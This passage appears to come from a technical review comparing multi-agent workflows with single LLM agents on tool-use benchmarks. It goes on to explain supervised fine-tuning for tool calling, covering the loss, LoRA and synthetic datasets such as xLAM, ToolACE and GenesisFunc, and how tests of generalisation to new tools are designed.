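Kim and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as single agents and in all four arrangements, keeping the prompts and tools the same. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 before the last two benchmarks, so the study covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks. The two right-hand columns show the change relative to a single agent's score, so +80.8% on Finance Agent is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

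| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
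| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus (+9.2%) and WorkBench (+5.6%). The average change across all benchmarks and arrangements was −0.3%, so a developer who knows nothing about the task has no reason to expect a team to improve results.

The trajectories explain the two extremes fairly well. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the lookup was instant and all three could see the inventory. In Finance Agent, one worker read regulatory news, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined three findings that hardly depended on one another. The two tasks differ in whether their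 parts can proceed separately. Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast, since the researchers' complexity score is nearly the same for both benchmarks (0.41 and 0.42).

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict success from the model's general ability, the numbers of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. They draw two rules from it. The first is that teams bring diminishing returns once a single agent is already good. In the regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

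0.040 − 0.236z

where z is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at z = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The reasoning is the same as for reviewers: the more an agent gets right, the more a team can spoil. But 45% is only a rough guide. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which would move the threshold a long way in either direction. The data also contain exceptions on both sides, with a gain for decentralised teams on WorkBench, where one agent scored 62.9%, and a large loss for centralised teams on Terminal-Bench, where one agent scored 34.4%.

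The second rule would matter more for tool use. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams do worse on tasks with many tools because each agent has too little budget left to handle them. Such a penalty is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it. They cite a negative coefficient (−0.096, p = 0.002) for the product of efficiency, meaning success relative to the number of turns, and the number of tools. Single agents are the most efficient, so this result seems to count against the conclusion, since efficiency helps less as the number of tools grows. The product of turn overhead and tool count does suggest a penalty for teams (−0.033), but it isn't statistically significant. For a task with 16 tools, Kim and colleagues actually recommend a decentralised team. The number of tools also varies only between benchmarks, which leaves effectively six data points, and after correcting for this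 they treat the pattern as only directional.

The full regression explains only about 37% of the variation in success on held-out configurations (R² = 0.373). A version with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures add very little. The full regression is better at ranking, and it identifies the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But those configurations come from the same six benchmarks as the data used to fit it. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, the regression had trouble predicting success rates on it. This limits its value to developers, who would want to use it on new benchmarks.

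### Six workflows on ten benchmarks, then on GAIA

Kim and colleagues tested general arrangements, while Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, rebuilt six published workflows in one framework and compared each with a single agent. All ran on GPT-4.1 with the same tools and scoring. In LLM-Debate, agents propose answers and argue over them. ChatEval, CAMEL and AutoGen organise conversations between agents with set roles. In Jarvis, a controller plans subtasks and hands them to executors. EvoAgent generates and refines variations of its agents' instructions.

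The researchers ran the main test three times. It had 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks, mostly mathematics, reasoning, reading and short programs. They then ran each workflow once on the 165 public questions of GAIA, which depend more on tools. Token counts are averages per task.

| Workflow | Ten benchmarks | Tokens | GAIA | Tokens on GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.65% | 23,713 | 37.58% | 459,653 |
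| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 30,037 | 36.36% | 1,573,919 |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | 103,023 | 38.18% | 1,886,518 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | 32,987 | 36.97% | 414,812 |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | 8,654 | 46.67% | 332,286 |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 7,725 | 39.39% | 468,587 |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 11,635 | 35.76% | 383,191 |

On the ten benchmarks, only EvoAgent beat the single agent overall, and it did so in all three runs. About two thirds of its lead came from one benchmark, a set of reasoning puzzles called BBH, where it scored 94.58% compared with the single agent's 78.33%. Without BBH, its lead shrinks from 3.05 points to 1.2.

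Some of the losing workflows were excellent at one thing. ChatEval scored 85.33% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its output, while the single agent scored 63.08%. On competition mathematics, ChatEval scored 4.44% and the single agent 48.89%. Part of ChatEval's weakness is that discussion can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Fu and colleagues examined 371 school mathematics problems on which the first agent, a "Math Expert", gave a clear numerical answer. The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers but changed 36 correct ones to wrong ones.

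The teams ranked very differently on GAIA. Jarvis scored seven points below the single agent on the ten benchmarks but nine points above it on GAIA, where it also used fewer tokens. EvoAgent scored slightly below the single agent on GAIA and used 3.4 times as many tokens. Across the six teams, the rank correlation between the two tests is −0.03, so a team's rank on the ten benchmarks did not help predict its rank on GAIA.

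With only one run of 165 questions, some of this is noise. EvoAgent's deficit is two questions. Jarvis's lead is 15 questions, or 9 points, and the margin of error is about 11 points if the runs are treated as independent samples. The results also depend on the model. When Fu and colleagues repeated the GAIA test with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, all six teams did worse than the single agent, which scored 30.91%. The best team, Jarvis, scored 26.06%. The single agent scored well below 45% with either model, so a 45% threshold would have left room for gains in both cases.

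Even without training, a workflow can be specific to the tasks and model its developers used to choose it. The roles, prompts and routing they selected may not suit a new benchmark. The practical remedy is to test a few workflows, and a single agent, on a sample of the new tasks with the model that will do the work.

The software around the agents may matter more than their arrangement. Fu and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 inside Claude Code, which created agents as each task required. It answered 66.67% of the GAIA questions correctly, far more than GPT-4.1 did in any of the seven configurations in the main comparison, and used an average of 52,985 tokens. The step limits and much of the surrounding software also differed, so this result can't show that creating agents on demand works better than fixed roles.

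### One agent playing every part

If all members of a team run on the same model, one agent might be able to do all their jobs. Jiawei Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, using a program that keeps a single conversation. At each role's turn, such as the planner's, the program adds that role's instructions to the conversation and asks the model for a reply. The tools and the rules for choosing the next role are the same as in the multi-agent version.

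This produces the same distribution of transcripts as the original team if tools return the same result for the same input, the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history, and the model either picks its words deterministically or uses the same random numbers in both versions. If the two transcripts match up to one step, the same model then continues the same text in both versions, so they also match at the next step.

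The proof assumes that each role reads the same text in both versions. In practice the single agent usually reads more, because it keeps the turns of every earlier role, while an agent in a real team may receive only a summary. Experiments are needed to show whether the extra context helps or distracts. Jiawei Xu and colleagues used workflows designed automatically by two programs, the existing AFlow and their own OneFlow, which favours fewer agents with longer instructions. The table shows GPT-4o mini's average scores over six benchmarks in coding, mathematics and question answering, with the total cost of running all six.

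| Designer of the workflow | Team score | One-agent score | Team cost | One-agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 78.88 | 77.68 | $6.28 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow | 78.95 | 79.35 | $2.14 | $1.71 |

The imitation lost most on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, with the AFlow workflow's score falling from 72.1 to 68.4. The other differences were small. On TravelPlanner, the study's one benchmark for planning and tool use, the single agent matched the teams' success rate at a lower cost.

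The savings come from the *KV cache*, where a model stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed. A single conversation can reuse the cache at every step, whereas separate agents may each have to process the shared text again. The dollar figures assume ideal caching, which the researchers couldn't observe with a closed model. When they ran the open model Qwen3-8B themselves, the time per task hardly changed, falling from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds for the AFlow workflow and rising from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds for OneFlow.

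Much of the apparent benefit of a team may come from its procedure, meaning the order of the steps and the instructions for each. This explanation could apply to most published workflows. It doesn't cover teams that save time by working in parallel, tasks with more text than fits in one conversation, or teams that mix different models or give each role its own fine-tuned weights.

Mixing models has not clearly improved results so far. A team of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5 on DROP, a reading test, beating any GPT-4o mini workflow but falling short of the 87.5 that a Haiku-only workflow scored. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points less on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points more.

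### Tasks that need a team

The results of all these comparisons depend on the tasks. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have mostly tested teams of agents on tasks that don't need a team. They listed the datasets used by each of 20 published methods for designing workflows, 121 in total including repeats. Of these, 85 consisted of single mathematics questions, short-answer questions or small programming exercises, which one competent agent can answer in one pass. Only 16 involved tools or an environment to act in.

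They then made some existing datasets harder without changing the questions, by bundling several questions about the same document into one task, bundling questions about different documents, or hiding the right document among decoys. On 200 original questions from MMLongBench-Doc, which asks about long documents, a single agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B scored 48.00% and a team with the same computing budget scored 40.50%. On the harder version, the single agent scored 12.33% and the team scored 51.61%.

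The reversal is large, but teams could be expected to win on the hardened tasks, which divide easily into parts and contain more material than one agent can usefully read at once. Guo and colleagues call the finding an existence result and don't claim to know how often hardening reverses the order. The finding fits Kim and colleagues' data, where teams gained most on financial research with separable parts, but it is weaker evidence of how many real tasks are like this.

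It also does little to contradict the imitation result, because the single agent in this comparison had to organise the work itself, while Jiawei Xu and colleagues gave their single agent the team's procedure to follow. An agent with the right procedure might close part of the gap by taking the questions one at a time. It would still have to keep everything in one conversation, which becomes a handicap when the documents exceed what the model can use.

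Even on tasks built for teams, a careless division doesn't help. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow*, from some of the same researchers, introduces BRAID, a benchmark whose tasks each bundle three or five questions with irrelevant documents or images. Qwen3.5-9B scored 17.38% as a single agent with tools and 15.49% in a workflow built by a simple greedy search. A more careful method raised the score to 22.21%. It breaks the task into its smallest parts, estimates how well each agent suits each part, then merges parts wherever that lowers a combined estimate of failures, time and new agents. Checking each subtask's output during the run, and reassigning or splitting only the subtasks that failed, raised the score to 23.80%. Also keeping a record of what each agent had done well raised it to 25.13%.

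The full method also helped stronger models. Guo and colleagues report gains of 7.15 to 11.97 points over a single agent for all six models they tried. The strongest, GPT-5.6-luna, rose from 41.99% to 49.37%. Like a rubric written from documentation, the method needs no training examples, only a description of each agent and of what each subtask should deliver. All its tests so far use fixed documents or questions and have a checkable answer, and none involves an environment that changes as the agents act.

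## Supervised fine-tuning on curated tool calls

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas workflows that use reviewers, rubrics or teams leave them fixed. Studies use nearly the same training procedure but very different examples, and a model can learn unintended habits from those examples.

### The loss on one call

A training example has an input x, which contains the request and the schemas, and a reference output y, which is the correct call. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it writes the whole call is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each given the input and the tokens before it. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of this product:

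L(θ) = −[log p(y₁ | x; θ) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ)]

Training adjusts the weights θ to make the loss small on average over all examples. Suppose that a model reads the gold request and both schemas, and assigns the following probabilities to the parts of the correct call. (The numbers are invented, and a real model might cut the call into more tokens.)

| Part of the call | Probability | Loss |
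|---|---|---|
| `metal_price` | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| `(metal="` | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| `XAU` | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| `")` | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Whole call | 0.39 | 0.936 |

Most of the loss comes from the metal code, because the model still assigns half the probability to other values, such as `XAG`. An optimiser calculates how each weight affects the loss and adjusts each one slightly to lower it. If repeated adjustments raise the probability of `XAU` to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.349 and the probability of the whole call rises to 0.71.

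The loss covers only text the model has to write. In the trajectory for five ounces of gold in yuan, that means the two calls and the final answer. The user's request and the tools' results are part of the input. If the loss also covered the results, the model would be trained to write `{"price_usd": 1919.76}`, which should come from the tool. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026), for example, computes the loss only on the assistant's turns.

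This loss compares the text of calls rather than their meaning. If the reference call omits the unit, training makes `metal_price(metal="XAU", unit="ounce")` less likely, even though it is just as correct because ounces are the default. The model therefore learns the dataset's conventions along with its correct answers.

During training, the model also predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens. In a long trajectory, it always continues from the earlier calls in the reference, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

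### Full-parameter training and LoRA

In *full-parameter* training, every weight in the model can change. This takes a lot of memory, and each fine-tuned version is as large as the original model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that training GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, in this way takes 1.2 terabytes of memory, and that each version takes up 350 gigabytes.

Their alternative, *low-rank adaptation* or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

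W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that sets the size of the addition. Only A and B change during training. The rank r is small, so these two matrices contain few numbers. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while A and B at r = 16 have 131,072 between them, or 0.8% as many. Studies of tool calling often use r = 16 and α = 32, as *ToolACE-DEV* does, or double both, as Laskar and colleagues do.

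A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from the original model. After training, developers can add BA to W₀ and run the model at its original speed. For GPT-3, LoRA cut training memory to 350 gigabytes, and with r = 4 on some of the matrices, a fine-tuned version took up only 35 megabytes beyond the shared original.

However, the addition can change a layer's output in at most r independent directions. Hu, Shen and colleagues argue that a few directions are enough to adapt a model to a task. The restriction may even help with tool calling. Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B both ways on three public datasets and tested it on held-out examples from the same source. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

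| Dataset | Before training | LoRA | Full-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6 | 88.0 | 80.4 |
| ToolACE | 28.1 | 30.4 | 22.8 |
| Glaive | 45.3 | 47.6 | 44.1 |

Full-parameter training made the model worse on two of the three datasets, even though the test examples resembled the training examples. Laskar and colleagues conclude that LoRA better preserves the model's existing abilities. That is plausible for a model already trained to use tools, but they compared the methods at only one model size, and a different learning rate might narrow the gap.

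### Making the examples

Writing thousands of correct calls by hand would be slow, so language models produce most of the examples in most datasets. Developers collect or invent tools, have a model generate requests and calls for them, and filter out the bad examples.

*APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Salesforce made the xLAM dataset. The researchers started with the 16,464 web APIs in ToolBench and removed those with unusable documentation, no parameters or no working server. They added 134 Python functions to the 3,539 APIs that remained. A program then picked one or more tools, a few example pairs and a prompt template, and a language model used these to write new requests with their calls. The templates covered four kinds of task: a single call, a choice between several tools, several calls to one tool, and several calls with several tools on offer. These are also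 categories of BFCL, on which the researchers tested their models, so practice with the same kinds of question may explain part of the improvement.

Every example had to pass three filters. The format filter checks that the call parses and uses only functions and arguments that exist, so it would remove `gold_price()`. The execution filter runs the call and would remove `metal_price(metal="gold")` if the server rejected that value. In the last filter, a language model checks whether the call and its result match the request. Only this filter could catch a working call for the wrong metal, such as `metal_price(metal="XAG")`.

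The next table shows what happened to 40,000 examples from each of three generators.

| Generator | Failed on format | Failed on execution | Failed on meaning | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 |

Of the calls that ran, the last filter rejected 32% from DeepSeek-Coder and 6% from DeepSeek-V2. The public dataset combines the examples that passed every filter from the two better generators. When Liu, Hoang and colleagues put rejected examples back into the training data, BFCL scores fell, more so for a model with 1.3 billion weights than for one with about 7 billion. The filter for meaning can still miss errors because it also relies on a language model, which may make the same mistakes as the generator.

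*ToolACE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses many invented tools to cover a wider range than public APIs offer. A language model read technical manuals, API documentation and similar texts and extracted a tree of things that software might do, such as getting a weather forecast or sending an email. It then wrote tool definitions for parts of the tree and varied them by adding parameters, changing types or imposing new constraints. The resulting pool contained 26,507 tools in 390 domains.

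The invented tools couldn't be run, so three language models played the user, the assistant and the tool in each dialogue, and the model playing the tool made up the results. The assistant model generated each action several times, and the program kept the action only if the attempts agreed. Since the calls couldn't be tested by running them, rules checked each one against its schema. Other models then checked whether the call contained values that appear nowhere in the request or instructions, whether the responses completed the task, and whether the made-up result suited the tool. These checks were split between models because a single model judged poorly when it had to do them all at once. Training on the filtered data gave better BFCL results than training on the larger unfiltered set.

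ToolACE also matches the difficulty of its examples to the model they will train. It measures difficulty by that model's average loss per token before training. An example that the model already gets right adds little, and one whose loss stays high after training is probably too hard. The user model therefore writes harder or easier requests as needed. In a test of three sets of 60,000 examples, taken from the easiest, middle and hardest parts of the data, the middle set worked slightly better than the other two.

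### What three public datasets contain

Glaive, the third dataset in Laskar and colleagues' study, mixes function calls with ordinary conversation. They removed 65,256 of its original 113,000 or so examples, more than half, as near-duplicates. The table describes the training data left in each dataset after they removed duplicates and set aside 1,500 examples for validation and testing.

| | xLAM | ToolACE (public part) | Glaive |
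|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 56,443 | 9,715 | 46,204 |
| Tools in the original pool | 3,673 | 26,507 | Unclear |
| Multi-turn dialogues | 0.0% | 4.5% | 92.6% |
| Examples with parallel calls | 54.2% | 17.2% | 0.0% |
| Examples with no call | 0.0% | 56.1% | 73.3% |
| Average calls per example | 1.69 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

The tool counts should be read with caution. Laskar and colleagues count 4,211 tools in xLAM, while its makers count 3,673. ToolACE's figure of 26,507 covers the whole pool, but only part of the data is public. At 0.79 calls per example, the public part contains fewer than 9,000 calls, so it can include calls to at most about a third of those tools. *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (2025) reports that the public part also lacks more complex, nested cases. Other researchers who train a model on "ToolACE"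 are therefore probably using much less varied data than the original model was trained on.

The datasets train models on different kinds of tasks. The xLAM dataset consists entirely of single requests that need at least one call. On the September 2024 version of BFCL, xLAM-7b-fc-r got none of the multi-turn tasks right, while ToolACE-8B got 14.37%. But larger xLAM models scored between 15% and 16%, so model size or other training data must matter too.

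When the assistant in ToolACE's dialogues doesn't call a tool, it may be refusing, asking for a missing detail, summarising a result or answering a question that needs no tool.

Examples that need no tool call make some of Laskar and colleagues' scores hard to interpret. If the test sets have the mix shown in the table, a model that never called a tool should be right on about 73% of Glaive's examples and 56% of ToolACE's. Yet Qwen3-4B scored only 47.6% and 30.4% after LoRA training on these datasets. Either the test sets have a different mix, or the scoring treats examples without a call differently. The xLAM scores don't have this problem, because every xLAM example needs a call.

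### GenesisFunc, a smaller and newer dataset

A more recent pipeline, *GenesisFunc* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), uses far fewer examples. It generated 4,500 dialogues from 1,000 BFCL tool definitions: 2,000 single-turn, 2,000 multi-turn, and 500 special cases in which no tool fits or the model can't fill in a parameter.

Gemini 2.5 Pro plays both the user and the assistant, and four other agents supervise them. The first picks the tools for a dialogue and adds similar and dissimilar distractors. The second records the kinds of situation covered in earlier dialogues and steers the generator towards new ones. The third selects tools for the request and fills in their parameters, including a random selection of the optional ones, which makes it harder for a model to learn a fixed rule about when to include them. The fourth chooses the best of four candidate dialogues.

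Rules and GPT-4o then check the results, and people review the roughly 5% of examples that fail a rule or get a low confidence score. This took about 15 hours of human work. Training Qwen3-8B on the data with LoRA took about half an hour on one GPU.

A more expensive generator may improve accuracy only slightly. When Xu, Deng and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open model Qwen3-32B as the generator, the trained model's BFCL accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 0.9 points. Increasing the number of dialogues per tool from one to five helped considerably, but increasing it from five to ten helped little.

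### What a model can learn by accident

Filtering out bad examples also removes evidence of how tool calls go wrong. APIGen discards any call that fails to run, so the xLAM training data contains no error messages and no examples of how to respond to them. Long trajectories have the same gap when developers cut the failures from them.

Cutting failed steps from the training data does have benefits. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to mark the steps in each trajectory that later steps relied on, and removed failed searches and other dead ends. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 6,196 trajectories and tested it on four sets of questions about images. With the pruned data, average accuracy rose from 48.35% to 50.04%, and the average number of messages per question fell from 23.9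 to 15.9. With about 1,100 questions, the gain in accuracy could be due to chance, but the drop in messages is large. These tests don't show how well the model performs when a tool stops working. One way to prepare a model for that is to add failures to the training data on purpose.

When Chen and colleagues had a model delete steps that merely looked redundant, accuracy fell to 44.32%, slightly below the 44.68% of the model without any fine-tuning. They found that a deleted step often contained a fact that a later step still used. In the five-ounce example, the equivalent would be deleting the call to `metal_price` but keeping `convert_currency(amount=9598.80, from="USD", to="CNY")`. The reference would then contain a number with no source in the earlier steps, and the loss would fall only if the model learned to produce such numbers.

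Examples from a stronger model can have the same effect without any pruning. If a schema specifies only that `metal` is a string, a large model may know that gold's code is XAU, while a small one can only memorise it or guess. To avoid this, ToolACE-DEV has the model generate its own later training data. The model writes tools and several candidate calls for each new request, and a majority vote selects the call to train on. But a vote can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

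Fixed tool names encourage a different kind of memorising. If every request about gold in the training data goes with `metal_price`, the model can lower its loss by linking the word "gold" to that name and ignoring the description. This shortcut fails when another company calls its tool `commodity_quote`. *HyFunc* (2026) explains that Hammer, a family of small tool-calling models, counters such overfitting with additional data and *function masking*. Masking replaces tool names with meaningless strings during training, so the model has to use the descriptions.

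Training examples without a call can make a model use tools too rarely. Suppose the model can't distinguish requests that need a tool from those that don't, and 56% of similar training examples contain no call. It then achieves the lowest loss by giving "no call" a probability of 56%. This uncertainty may be more common with a new set of tools, so the model could omit many calls it should make, and experiments have measured such harm. Training on xLAM carries the opposite risk of unnecessary calls, because the reference answer always contains a call.

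The risk doesn't always materialise. When Liu, Hoang and colleagues trained xLAM-7B from a DeepSeek-Coder model, irrelevance detection on BFCL rose from 57.08% to 80.42%. Their training data may have included more than the public dataset. A model that reads schemas better may also be better at telling when none of them fits.

Even a large share of training examples without a tool call does not guarantee good judgement elsewhere. ACEBench, another tool-calling benchmark, has special cases in which a request contains missing, malformed or irrelevant information. In Xu, Deng and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B handled 46.60% of these correctly, while ToolACE-8B, the same model after training on ToolACE, handled 1.00%. A score so close to zero may mean that the model declined in a form the scorer didn't recognise, but even then, the behaviour it learned in training did not transfer to the new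 test.

### Learning formats, tools and schemas

Lower loss can come from three different kinds of learning, and only two of them should help with a new tool.

| What the model learns | On the gold request | Use for a new tool |
|---|---|---|
| The call format | To write a call that parses, not a sentence about prices | Helps if the new system uses the same format |
| Particular tools | That questions about gold go to `metal_price` | None, and it can lead to calls to a missing tool |
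| How to read a schema | To find in the description that `metal` is required and that XAU means gold | Helps |

Learning the format can produce very large gains in a weak model. Before training on ToolACE, the two smallest Qwen-1.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion weights, could hardly produce structured output. Liu, Huang and colleagues report a marked improvement afterwards. DeepSeek-Coder's score on BFCL rose from 40.41% to 85.65% when it was fine-tuned into xLAM-7B. Part of that rise may come only from learning to write calls in the expected form. Newer models already know common formats, so they have less to gain from learning them.

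Ordinary fine-tuning seems to be a poor way to store knowledge of individual tools. Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTool*, point out that fine-tuned models still need the documentation even for tools from their training data. They instead store each tool in its own LoRA addition. Each training example appears both with and without the documentation, so that the model has to learn to work without it. A small network sets how much of each tool's addition to mix in for a given request. On BFCL, this gave 4.22% higher accuracy, in relative terms, than the best method that put documentation in the prompt, and needed up to 94% less computation. However, each new tool needs its own examples and training.

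Varying the tools is probably the best way to encourage schema reading. Liu, Huang and colleagues sorted ToolACE's tools into 30 groups and trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 30,000 examples from 6, 14 or all 30 of them. BFCL accuracy rose with the number of groups, and the models improved most at judging whether any tool fits. Memorising any one tool helps less when the same number of examples covers more kinds of tool. But more groups also cover more of the subjects in BFCL, so familiarity with those subjects could explain some of the gain.

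ToolACE-DEV trains the skill more directly. The model practises writing a tool's full definition from a short description before it sees any calls. The complete method, including the self-generated data, raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 54.11 to 67.82 on the API-Bank benchmark, but only from 76.60 to 77.03 on the T-Eval benchmark. These figures don't separate the effect of the definition-writing exercise from that of the later stages.

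GenesisFunc allows a rough comparison between general skill and knowledge of particular tools. Its training dialogues are new, but their tool definitions come from BFCL, so a better BFCL score can reflect either kind of learning. API-Bank and ACEBench use other tools. Xu, Deng and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on all three benchmarks, then added ACEBench's tool definitions to those from BFCL and trained the model again.

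| Benchmark | Before training | Trained with BFCL tools | Trained with BFCL and ACEBench tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 83.20 | 88.55 | 87.89 |
| API-Bank | 55.56 | 64.79 | 65.11 |
| ACEBench | 70.79 | 78.64 | 81.87 |

On ACEBench, the model gained 7.85 points from training that excluded the benchmark's tools and another 3.23 when the training included them. About 70% of the total gain therefore came from learning that transferred to new tools, whether of the format, schema reading or both. The split is approximate because some ACEBench tools may resemble BFCL's, and adding tools to the pool also added new dialogues to learn from. API-Bank's score barely changed when the ACEBench tools were added, which suggests that most of the extra 3.23 points came from familiarity with those tools.

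## What makes a test of generalisation fair

Researchers use words like "unseen" and "out-of-domain" for tests of very different difficulty. Even on the same test, a model can score well on one measure of generalisation and poorly on another. An apparent advantage of fine-tuning or a workflow can also come from something else, such as a lenient judge or a better list of tools.

### Degrees of newness

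Suppose a developer trains a model on finance tools, including `metal_price`. The table lists six kinds of test, roughly in order of distance from the training data.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The request | "How much is a gram of silver?", with `metal_price` on offer |
| The tool's name | The same tool under the name `commodity_quote` |
| The tool | `bond_yield`, another finance tool from the same collection |
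| The category | `weather_forecast`, from a part of the collection that the training left out |
| The dataset or call format | Another team's weather requests, which need Python code instead of JSON |
| The domain | A shop's order system, where the agent looks up, changes and cancels orders |

Qin and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model, ToolLLaMA, at three of these levels within ToolBench: new requests for familiar tools, new tools in familiar categories, and tools in new categories. All the tools came from one online marketplace, RapidAPI, so even the hardest level used the same documentation style and call format. They also tested the model on a new dataset, APIBench, another team's collection of machine-learning tools.

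*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tests generalisation to a new domain. Its training data contains only workspace tools, while the test has 17 online-shopping tools that share no name, argument or type of object with them. Some tasks require the agent to refrain from an action, such as cancelling an order that has already shipped.

The ranking is only approximate, because a new domain in a familiar format may be easier than familiar tools in a new format. *ToolCompass* (2026) tests models on entire held-out domains, but points out that tools from different domains can implement the same function. For example, a model that can cancel meetings already has part of the skill it needs to cancel orders.

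"Unseen" can also refer to combinations of tools rather than the tools themselves. *GOAT* (2025) describes results on the unseen part of its own benchmark as evidence about new combinations of APIs. A separate test on RestBench, which covers film and music services, shares no APIs or domains with the training data.

A test can use new requests, new tools, or both. *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests all four combinations of seen and unseen requests and tools. With unseen tools, its training method beat the best alternative training data by 18.4% on requests that had appeared in training without a suitable tool, but by only 2.8% on new requests. *MetaForge* (2026) similarly separates datasets from tools, and in one test it replaces the 10 tools from training with 8 others.

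Test tools can also vary in how much they differ from the training tools. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) compares the documentation of each test tool with that of the training tools and reports success by level of similarity. It classifies a task that needs several tools by the one least similar to the training tools. Separate results for each level are more informative than a single "unseen" score, which could mostly reflect success on near-copies of the training tools.

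### Three measures that can disagree

Let B and T be the accuracy of a base model and its fine-tuned version on familiar tools, and B′ and T′ their accuracy on new tools. Three measures of the fine-tuned model's generalisation are:

- its accuracy on the new tools, T′
- its gain over the base model on those tools, T′ − B′
- its *retention*, T′/T, the share of its accuracy on familiar tools that it keeps

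The following numbers are invented.

| | Familiar tools | New tools | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 24% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model | 80% | 48% | 60% |
| Gain | +50 points | +24 points | |

The base model has better retention, but the fine-tuned model gets twice as many new calls right. It would stay ahead until its accuracy on them fell below 24%, a retention of 30%. A developer who wants the most correct calls should choose the fine-tuned model.

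Retention matters more to someone who measured 80% accuracy before launch and planned around that figure. But it favours weak models, since a model that gets 2% right on both sets has perfect retention. Low retention may also mean that the new tools are harder. In this example, the base model had no training on either set and still lost a fifth of its accuracy. If the fine-tuned model had lost the same share, it would have scored 64%. It scored 16 points below that, probably because some of its skill was specific to the familiar tools.

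When every method starts from the same base model, gain and accuracy rank the methods in the same order, because the gain subtracts the same B′ from each. With different base models, the two rankings can differ. A method that raises a weak model from 20% to 50% has a gain of 30 points, while one that raises a strong model from 70% to 75% has a gain of only 5, even though the second system makes half as many mistakes as the first.

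### What "tuning-free" can claim

Some systems are hard to place in Qu and colleagues' distinction between tuning-free and tuning-based methods, such as those with prompts that developers optimise on examples. In *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a language model reads records of earlier runs and rewrites the tool descriptions to explain when each tool works best. No weights change, and *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* counts optimised descriptions as tuning-free. But the new descriptions contain lessons from particular examples, which may not apply elsewhere, as with Ta and colleagues' BFCL-tuned reviewer prompts.

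Another case is a frozen model paired with a trained helper. Qin and colleagues trained a retriever, a small model that picks relevant APIs from ToolBench's thousands. On a 100-point measure of how well the right APIs rank among the top five, it averaged 84.9, compared with 45.4 for a general-purpose model from OpenAI. A workflow with this retriever benefits from supervised training on ToolBench even if the main model has never had any. ToolkenGPT goes further by representing each tool as a new token with trained weights. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists it under supervised fine-tuning, although it notes that the original language model stays frozen.

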